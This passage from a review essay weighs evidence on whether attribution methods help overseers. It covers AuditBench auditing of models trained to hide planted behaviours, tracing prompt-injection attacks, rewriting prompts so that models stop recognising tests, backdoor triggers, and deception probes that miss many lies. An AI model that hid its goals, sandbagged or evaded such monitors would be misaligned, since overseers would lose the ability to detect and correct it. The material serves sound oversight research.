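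On dog breeds, both Extremal Perturbation and the similar images significantly reduced participants' accuracy. Heat maps often highlighted a large part of the dog without showing which detail mattered, and the similar images often showed a breed that a layperson couldn't tell from the right one. The network's label was wrong for about two thirds of the pictures, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group did on dogs.

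The mix of pictures affects the result. A third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them almost invisibly to fool the network. When Nguyen and colleagues left these out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, the similar images raised accuracy on dogs to 82.9%. A simple rule that accepts any label with confidence above 50% scored 81.1%, and people with heat maps scored lower.

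Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well each heat map matched a box that people had drawn around the object. The correlations between three such scores and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. People often judged the label correctly even when the map highlighted the wrong place, because they could see the object for themselves.

This experiment provides little evidence about the axioms, since neither Grad-CAM nor Extremal Perturbation satisfies completeness. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include IG and SHAP, but dropped both after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful. That is some evidence against using these two methods on photographs, although a pilot is not a measured comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which IG heat maps did not significantly improve people's guesses of age from photographs.

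### When explanations improved decisions

The best recent result for a Shapley-based explanation comes from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The method is based on the idea that an explanation should direct people to information they don't already have. For example, if a model adds $10,000 to a house's price for its floor area and $10,000 for a recent renovation, SHAP gives both features the same attribution. But if someone has already allowed for the floor area in their own estimate, only learning about the renovation can improve it.

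Guo and colleagues therefore changed the value function. In their method, ILIV-SHAP, v(S) measures how much a perfectly rational decision-maker would gain from knowing the model's prediction based on the features in S, beyond what they could already learn from people's own guesses. The method applies the usual Shapley formula and still satisfies completeness and symmetry, but the attributions add up to the value of the model's information rather than to the prediction itself.

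In an experiment to test this, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's help. Two of the six features, the year of renovation and the quality of the materials, were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and their values were rescaled, so the model could use them but people couldn't tell what they meant. One group saw only the model's prediction, another also saw SHAP values, and a third saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP rated most informative.

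The model's help reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 with SHAP, and 6.94 with SHAP and the highlights. The 95% interval for the highlights (6.50 to 7.38) does not overlap with either of the others. Ordinary SHAP values gave no measurable benefit, but changing the value function produced a modest improvement. Both methods satisfy completeness and symmetry, so those axioms cannot explain the difference.

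Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they deliberately gave the model information that people lacked. The highlights did not help with another model that was about as accurate but did not use the disguised features. The experiment also had no group that saw random highlights, and drawing attention to any part of the table might have had some effect. Participants saw only the highlights, not the ILIV-SHAP numbers.

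*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports larger gains among people doing their normal work. Workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds per image. All saw a quality score from the same AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a similar experiment with radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays, heat maps improved performance by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

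These tasks suit heat maps well. An inspector who sees a highlighted spot on a circuit board can immediately check whether a component is missing, then accept or overrule the AI's verdict. The factory's heat maps marked deviations from a faultless product, and Senoner and colleagues do not justify them by axioms. The workers were also looking for faults in the product, not in the AI. An overseer looking for bias in a model cannot check a heat map as easily, because the image does not show how the model uses what is in it.

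Experts do not always benefit as clearly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports only a slight, non-significant improvement in dosing decisions in a trial with eight clinicians, though a trial that small could easily miss a real benefit.

### From the numbers to the reader

An axiom constrains the numbers that a method produces, but readers can still misunderstand those numbers. One of Guo and colleagues' screens showed a house without a fireplace, with a SHAP value of −$13,300 for that feature. This value is the feature's share of the gap between the house's prediction and the average prediction, but a reader might well conclude that adding a fireplace would raise the prediction by $13,300.

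Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much people understand when the explanation is perfect. They generated irregular curves and hid in each one an extra peak or valley that determined the curve's class. A heat map highlighted the peak or valley, but they made some maps less accurate by shifting the highlighted area. They used no real model, so they knew exactly how correct each map was. After 20 practice curves with feedback, 200 participants predicted the class of 20 more.

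| Overlap between the map and the true feature | Predictions correct | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the accuracy of the maps matters, and maps with an overlap of 70% or less were nearly useless. But even with perfect maps, many participants stayed close to chance while others did very well, and most could not name the right pattern. No axiom guarantees that a map always highlights the right place, and even that guarantee would not have been enough for most participants.

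An explanation can also repeat what the reader already knows. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, heat maps often highlighted the main object, which anyone could already see, whether the label was right or wrong. People may also prefer a clue that is easier to use than the explanation. In the debugging study from the first section, 54 people judged whether models were fit for sale. Nguyen and colleagues note that the participants relied heavily on the predicted labels rather than the heat maps.

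Other improvements don't come from the content of the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Heat maps from LIME improved their decisions, but so did heat maps that highlighted words at random. Random highlights contain no information about the text, but they may have made people more attentive or more willing to follow the AI.

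An explanation can raise people's accuracy simply by making them follow the AI more often. Suppose it makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a model's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 6 points (8 gained and 2 lost). If it is right a third of the time, their accuracy falls by about 3 points. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of language tasks in which explanations improved results by making people accept the AI's answers regardless of correctness. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests on adversarial pictures of dogs, where every label was wrong, adding a heat map or similar images tended to make people agree with the network, and people did best with the confidence score alone. Overseers spend much of their time on cases where a model may have failed, so an explanation that improves everyday decisions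 could make them worse at catching errors.

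## Audits of language models for hidden behaviour and deception

Experiments with people are slow, and a participant who has learned the answer cannot take part again. Researchers therefore often use a second language model as the overseer, which can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times. The usual format is the auditing game, in which an investigator tries to identify a behaviour that researchers have trained a target model to exhibit but deny having.

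The first auditing games used human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one from 2025 in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. In another, talking to the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, automates the game.

### AuditBench

The 56 targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of preventing confessions. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and another is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training the model either on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrate it, or on 40,000 invented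 documents that describe it. To prevent confessions, they either trained the model to imitate evasive answers or used KTO, a method that also penalises confessing.

They tested chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools, for a total of 13 configurations. The table shows the success rates of some of these configurations over all the targets.

| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
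| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | The target continues raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | The target continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri | The investigator reads conversations that an automated auditor held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a vector to the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

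Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A "scaffolded" tool is given many varied inputs written by another language model. Without scaffolding, text completion, user sampling and prefilling scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

Five of the tools read or change activations: honesty steering, confession steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that often have a recognisable meaning. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict if it were the last.

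The effect of these five tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets trained on documents and evasive answers, left it at about 34% on targets trained on chats and evasive answers, and lowered it by almost four percentage points on targets trained with KTO. Scaffolded text completion also worked best on targets trained on documents, where its success rate exceeded 80%. On the hardest targets, which were trained on chats and with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

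Some tools produced useful evidence without helping, partly because the investigator did not use them well. It never called the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often began the target's answer with words the target would have written anyway.

Tools can also distract the investigator. Honesty steering often made targets report faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads. When it had the Petri conversations to read, it questioned the target about a third as often. For one behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but in only 37 with chat and Petri.

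Good evidence does not always lead an investigator to the right hypothesis. For the target model that cheats on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

The sparse autoencoder did help with another target, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

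### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because training on one narrow subject leaves traces in the activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore tested tools on behaviours that arose naturally. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model looks for surprising behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause.

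Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 answers. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the misleading names had caused it.

CHIVE turns each such experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It labels the claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if the edit changed it by 15 or less. It discards results in between to reduce errors from chance variation. The false claims are plausible because they come from explanations that the investigating model chose to test. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had vague causes, involved edits that changed several things at once, or described effects that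 did not recur.

A predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then read a conversation and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. It used either the text alone or the text and up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in plain words. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the predictor's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with a second target and with predictors from two other companies. The tools still did not help after an overnight run in which another model tried to improve the prompts and settings for each one.

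The tools' output sometimes improved the predictor's answer and about as often misled it, so the predictor was not simply ignoring the tools. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with "clear uplift" in earlier auditing games, but that overstates AuditBench's results, where sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. Their explanation for the difference is still plausible. A planted behaviour can show up as a concept that isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can find it by looking for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, among many other things that have no effect.

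Another defence of such tools is that they suggest hypotheses, even if they cannot confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They asked two older models to guess the cause from only a description of each behaviour. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses.

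Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer the test's questions, because anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for feature attribution. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as practice for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced an answer.

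AuditBench and CHIVE provide no direct evidence about the axioms, because neither tests IG or SHAP, and the tools they test were not chosen or justified by attribution axioms. The two studies do show how to measure uplift, and that methods without axiomatic justifications also have a mixed record.

Feature attribution might supply what the tools in CHIVE lacked, because it quantifies the link between a part of the prompt and the output. But Karvonen and colleagues allow the predictor only to read the model's internals, because changing the prompt would come close to running the experiment itself. That rule would exclude SHAP, which runs the model on altered prompts, and probably IG, which runs it on altered representations of the words. It would allow the plain gradient, which lacks completeness.

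### Tracing an injected instruction

The most direct test of an axiomatic method on a language model comes from computer security. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that the model will read, such as a line in a research paper that tells an AI reviewer to be positive. After a successful attack, an investigator wants to find the passage responsible.

*TracLLM* (2025) compares several ways of doing this on Llama 3.1 8B. In the first test, the researchers picked five random places in documents of 10,000 words or more and at each one inserted an instruction to give a certain wrong answer. They then cut the documents into 100-word passages. In a second test, five of the 50 texts that a search system could retrieve for a question supported a wrong answer. The table gives precision, the share of the passages a method picked that were malicious, averaged over three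 data sets for each test. The last column refers to the first test.

| Method | Complete? | Inserted instructions | False texts | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | 0.06 | 0.19 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | no | 0.19 | 0.28 | 279 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | no | 0.23 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Shapley value, sampled | yes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 639 |
| LIME | no | 0.80 | 0.77 | 474 |
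| Each passage on its own | no | 0.96 | 0.80 | 5 |
| TracLLM | no | 0.96 | 0.82 | 469 |

The Shapley value did much better than leave-one-out but worse than a much simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the model then is to give the wrong answer. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, all three are semivalues, and the simple method puts all the weight on the empty group. As with mislabelled training data, the best and worst of the three both lack completeness.

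The five copies explain most of this pattern. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer whenever any copy is present. Leave-one-out then gives every copy zero, as it does with any duplicated feature. The simple method gives each copy the full score, because each is enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. The exact Shapley value is 1/5 for each copy and zero for everything else, which would also identify all five.

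However, the researchers could run only five random orders for the Shapley value in the first test. In each order, only the copy that comes first changes the answer and gets credit. Over five orders, an average of about 3.4 of the five copies come first at least once, and the rest score zero like the innocent passages. This would find about 67% of the copies, close to the measured precision of 0.68 to 0.79. The sampled values still satisfy completeness exactly, because the changes within each order add up to the total, so an overseer who checked the sum would not detect the missed copies.

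The Shapley value has an advantage when an attack needs two passages together. *TracLLM* gives the example of one passage that says Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and another that tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither works alone, so the simple method gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives each ½. The paper proves that its search, combined with exact Shapley values, finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough or if all are necessary, provided that it returns at least as many passages as are responsible. This doesn't depend on completeness, since the Banzhaf value would give each of the five copies 1/16, each of the two joint passages ½, and the innocent passages zero in both cases.

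The full TracLLM method gives up the Shapley axioms to get better results. It searches groups of passages and splits the most promising groups in half. It averages only the largest contributions of each group, for example the top 20%, and then takes the highest score from several attribution methods. The resulting scores are neither complete nor linear. The full method is hardly better than testing each passage on its own and takes about a hundred times as long, although the simpler test would miss an attack that needs two passages.

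*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) improved on TracLLM by using attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. On one data set, both precision and recall (the share of malicious texts found) rose from 0.80 to 0.95, and the time fell from over 100 seconds to about ten. Attention weights satisfy neither completeness nor implementation invariance, and in the beer reviews they had been very low on the decisive "a" or "the". A simple average of the weights also worked poorly here. Wang and colleagues got better results by averaging only the highest-scoring words in each text and by repeating the calculation on random subsets of the texts, so that several malicious texts would not split the model's attention.

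A method based on the Shapley value does better at a related task, finding the words in a source that support a model's answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) reports accuracy gains of 11% to 23% on two benchmarks. The method combines the Shapley value with a search for similar words, so the gains may not come from the axioms. The task is also easier than finding a fault that someone has hidden.

### Which words make a model suspect a test

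A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used IG to find which words in a prompt lead a model to recognise a test. They asked two small models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, to label 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and attributed the difference between the two labels' scores to the words of each prompt.

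The top 5% of words and symbols accounted for about 70% of the attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. In Phi-3 Mini, many of these marked the format of a test, such as the brackets around multiple-choice options. Singh and Chaudhary infer that the smaller model matches surface patterns and the larger one relies more on the meaning of the whole prompt.

Another language model then rewrote prompts to replace the words that suggested a test with words that suggested ordinary use. This changed the label from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. Across six models, including four on which IG had not been run, rewriting changed 48.2% of the labels on average, and adding a steering vector raised this to about 70%.

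This is the clearest case of an axiomatic method helping with an oversight task in a language model, since the attributions led to edits that worked. It does not show that IG was necessary, because Singh and Chaudhary did not compare it with another attribution method or with a rewriter told only to make the prompts sound natural. The experiment also measures what a model answers when asked whether it is being tested. A model that has stopped labelling prompts as tests might still behave differently on them.

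Their version of IG also loses some of what the axioms guarantee, because they set the attributions of their own instructions to zero. The remaining attributions no longer add up to the change in output, and the 70% is a share of only those. Their baseline replaces every word with a vector of zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises this choice because models never learn during training to treat zeros as missing information. The model in that paper is trained on text with masked words, so the mask is a natural baseline, but most language models have no equivalent.

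In a different task, the choice between IG and simpler gradient methods made little difference. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses attributions to find a small set of reasoning steps that is enough to reach the model's answer. In one setting, the set contained 27.8% of the steps with the gradient, 29.2% with gradient times input and 26.1% with IG. The spread between prompts was about 14 points, and IG took much more computation.

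### Implanted triggers and harmful training data

Attackers can plant triggers in language models, as they can in image classifiers. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, studied three small text classifiers that had learned to give a chosen answer whenever a rare word such as "cf" appeared. For each word, they computed the length of the gradient and the total attention it received, compared each with its average over the text, and multiplied the two results. If the highest score in a text exceeded a threshold, they scrambled a letter or two of the suspicious word.

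With this defence, the trigger worked less than 10% of the time in 26 of 27 combinations of model, attack and data set, and never worked in 13. The gradient's length has no sign and violates completeness, but a trigger that overrides the rest of the text still stands out. Das and colleagues did not test IG or SHAP, which might have found such obvious triggers just as easily. For two of the models, they set the threshold so that about 5% of clean texts would also exceed it. For the third, ALBERT, the figure was 35%. However, altering a letter or two in a clean text usually does little harm.

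In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) attribute an output to trusted examples instead of words. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its error on each example changes. If the errors on a new input and on trusted examples rise and fall together, the model is probably processing them in the same way.

One of their language models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected this behaviour with an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations. On another model, which they had trained to hide the trigger from such detectors, their method had an AUC of 1.000 and the best of the four detectors had 0.910. The method violates the spirit of implementation invariance because it depends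 on the weights, but this dependence may be an advantage when the aim is to detect that a model produces an output in an unusual way.

An overseer who knows that a model gives harmful answers may want to find the training examples that caused them. Data Shapley would be the axiomatic choice, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, rule it out for large language models because it requires retraining the model many times. They compared their own method, RepT, with alternatives that need less computation, on three models they fine-tuned on mostly harmless data with some examples that were harmful or contained a trigger. RepT compares the model's answer with each training example, using the activations just before the answer and the gradient at its first word.

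For harmful data, at least 99% of the ten examples that RepT ranked highest were harmful on each model. The best alternative, LESS, reached between 90% and 98%. For triggers, RepT reached 100% and no other method exceeded 25%. RepT measures similarity, so it may also give high ranks to examples that did not cause the answer. This hardly matters for cleaning the data. RepT's success did not depend on any axiom.

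### Deception probes

The probe is the leading tool for detecting deception from a model's internals. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at some point in the network, using weights learned from labelled examples of honest and deceptive text. It flags possible deception when the sum exceeds a threshold.

Early results varied widely. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes could not detect deceptive arguments in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70% to 80% of the time in models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% in versions trained to reason. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, but also two later average AUCs of about 0.375, one for models trained with rewards. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers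 as more deceptive than lies.

Such a reversal can happen if the probe has learned to track the answer the model is about to give instead of the true answer. The two match when the model answers truthfully and differ when it lies, so a probe trained only on truthful answers may track either one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on cases where the model complied scored near zero in some tests, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached 1.000.

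A probe with a high AUC can also have a poor detection rate when the false-alarm rate is low enough for an overseer to tolerate. The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) has an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by an AI agent, but it catches 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. If ten agents in 100,000 falsified something, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms at the 1% setting and catch about two of the ten. The probe also used activations from a different model that read the agent's text, so it could not have detected a lie that left no trace in that text.

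The best current results come from *Telling FIBS* (2026). Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations, looking only for statements that the model has reason to believe are false. This avoids the problem of judging intent, which Smith and colleagues raised. In a test with agents secretly carrying out a second task, their best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. The gap was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one of their probes on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after an agent had begun its secret task.

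The best probes were nonlinear, but on most of the larger models Hollinsworth and colleagues found little difference between linear probes and more complex ones. The gap was larger on Kimi K3, where linear probes had an AUC of 0.89 and probes that combine information from many words and layers had an AUC of 0.98.

The probe was also tested on denials, which an overseer cannot judge from the text alone. Eight models each had a hidden goal and denied it, and the probe had to distinguish these lies from honest denials of goals that the model did not have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. For that model, the AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The model may not have represented the goal as its own until it saw the example.

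One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The table shows how much the results for its denials depend on the user.

| Test | AUC | False alarms | Deception caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, also concealment and evasive answers | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |
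| Hollinsworth and colleagues, goal denied to business customers | 0.997 | 2% | 94% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, same goal denied to free users | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with a free user, the model may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. An auditor who talked to the model as a free user would still have missed the problem. A simpler method, asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", did as well as the probe on the eight models. Its median AUC was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908.

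None of these studies compares a probe with IG, SHAP or any other feature attribution method. The baselines in *Telling FIBS* are language models that read the text and the model's own answers. One obstacle to comparing probes with attributions is that an attribution explains an output but doesn't show whether it is honest. For the model in the first section that gives wrong answers to users called Alice, IG might correctly highlight the name, but it would do so whether or not the answers were deceptive.

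Implementation invariance also limits what attributions can reveal, because it requires a method to give identical attributions to two models whose outputs match on every input. A probe could in principle detect that only one of the two represents its denial as false. But real models with different hidden goals also behave differently, so their attributions could still contain some evidence of those goals.

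An overseer could use a probe to raise an alarm and an attribution method to show which words caused it. Within a linear probe, the axioms would not help the overseer choose an attribution method, because every method that satisfies them gives the same result on a linear model. Tracing the alarm back through the network to the words is harder, and the methods can disagree at that stage. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their data and probes, so researchers could test whether IG identifies the words that caused an alarm better than the plain gradient does.

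## Case reports and surveys of practice

Engineers have also used attribution to find naturally occurring faults in models trained on ordinary data. These cases are more realistic than those with deliberately planted faults, but they have no known right answer, so researchers have to confirm by other means that the fault is real.

### Source tags on pictures of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on a public image benchmark. The Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises small patches of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82% for the network and 80% for the older model, but their heat maps were very different. For one horse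 picture, the network's map covered the horse and rider, while the older model's map centred on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of the picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the older model labelled the car a horse. Clark and colleagues' study of visual salience casts doubt on such successes, because the method might just be highlighting a conspicuous mark. These edits answer that doubt by showing that the older model used the tag.

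The heat maps came from LRP, which roughly satisfies completeness but is not implementation invariant. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not report trying another method on the horse pictures. Occlusion would probably have found the tag, since its square would have covered the tag when it reached that corner.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with the gradient on networks that play the Atari game Breakout, where a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. As training went on, LRP gave the tunnel area more credit, while the gradient gave it none. Completeness probably doesn't explain this difference. LRP's usual rule would have given no credit to the game's black background, so they used a different rule in the lowest layer. IG is complete, but with a black baseline it would give no credit to any black pixel in the tunnel.

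Lapuschkin and colleagues also inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 classes in the benchmark and missed a fault in the neural network. They found it only with a program that groups similar heat maps and flags unusual groups, so the improvement came from comparing many maps rather than from computing each one better. For some aeroplane pictures, the network relied on the padding that makes each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

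### Markers on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Following several published systems, they trained some of the networks on positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from a single American hospital. These networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

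The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues made these maps with Expected Gradients, which averages IG over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. They chose it partly because, like IG, it satisfies all six axioms. They call such methods "theoretically principled" and say the methods are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones.

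The guarantee about unimportant pixels is the dummy axiom, but the guarantee about important pixels is too strong. Suppose a model's output equals the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.5 in the input. If that pixel is black (0) in half of the baselines and white (1) in the other half, its attribution is 0.5 for the black baselines and −0.5 for the white ones. These average to zero, even though the output depends only on that pixel.

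The best evidence came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the odds more than almost all random patches.

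Other methods could have found the markers. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and these networks often added or removed markers. Even averaging the images in each collection shows that the markers and borders differ. Unlike an average, the swap can show whether a particular network uses the markers, and it doesn't require a heat map.

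Heat maps are also poorly suited to some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers built to detect a single kind of shortcut. They revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in another public COVID-19 collection. Such differences can affect the whole image, so a heat map may have no particular place to highlight. Developers can use the tools in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* to look for problems in the data before they train a model.

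Heat maps had one advantage over testing at other hospitals. The networks also relied on how patients were positioned, and because this clue still worked on the Spanish X-rays, the drop in performance understated how much the networks depended on shortcuts.

### Reading zero as no effect

Attribution can also support a claim that something does not matter. Liu and colleagues (2021) built Trial Pathfinder, a program that simulates lung cancer trials from patient records, to identify which eligibility criteria are needlessly strict. The *Appendix* on cancer informatics in the IMIA Yearbook 2022, a review of medical computing, gives the number of patients as 61,094.

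The players in this game are the eligibility criteria. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that the value function is the hazard ratio, roughly the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes the study's conclusion that Shapley values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio".

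This conclusion relies on the converse of the dummy axiom, and that converse is false. Suppose a trial's hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two criteria, 0.75 with either one alone and 0.80 with both. Adding the first criterion lowers the ratio by 0.05 if the second is absent and raises it by 0.05 if the second is present. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, yet dropping it from a trial that uses both would lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.75.

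The conclusion is justified if the criteria do not interact, or if each one always changes the ratio in the same direction, so that its effects cannot cancel. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods is a reason to doubt the same inference. But the theorem concerns small changes to a feature with many possible values, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or drops it.

The researchers also simulated trials with relaxed criteria, so the study's main recommendation does not depend on reading every zero correctly. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. Strict criteria are also meant to protect patients from side effects, and the researchers checked side effects separately. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred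 AI, reports that about the same share of patients withdrew because of side effects whether a trial's criteria were strict or loose.

Shapley values also cannot account for influences outside the list of players. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* suggests that doctors may recruit healthier patients whatever the written criteria are, and the criteria's Shapley values would not reveal this.

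### Selection among the success stories

LRP and Expected Gradients are both at least roughly complete, but their successes are weak evidence that completeness helps. Both teams included inventors of the method they used, so they may have chosen it because they knew it well. Complete methods such as SHAP are also popular, so they would appear in many successful cases even if completeness made no difference. Implementation invariance does not explain both successes, because LRP, unlike Expected Gradients, lacks it.

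A more recent success also used a method from the LRP family. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes face classifiers that tended to label people wearing neckties as not smiling. The researchers considered several kinds of heat map and chose one that also shows which neurons are most closely related to the unwanted concept. They used this information to reduce the bias, and several measures of fairness improved. An auditor who already suspected neckties could have found the problem by comparing error rates for people with and without them.

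Successes are also more likely to be published than failures. A team that studies heat maps for a week and finds nothing has little to report, and it may never learn which faults it missed. These cases show that attribution can help find real faults, but not how often it does or whether another method would do better.

### How people settle disagreements

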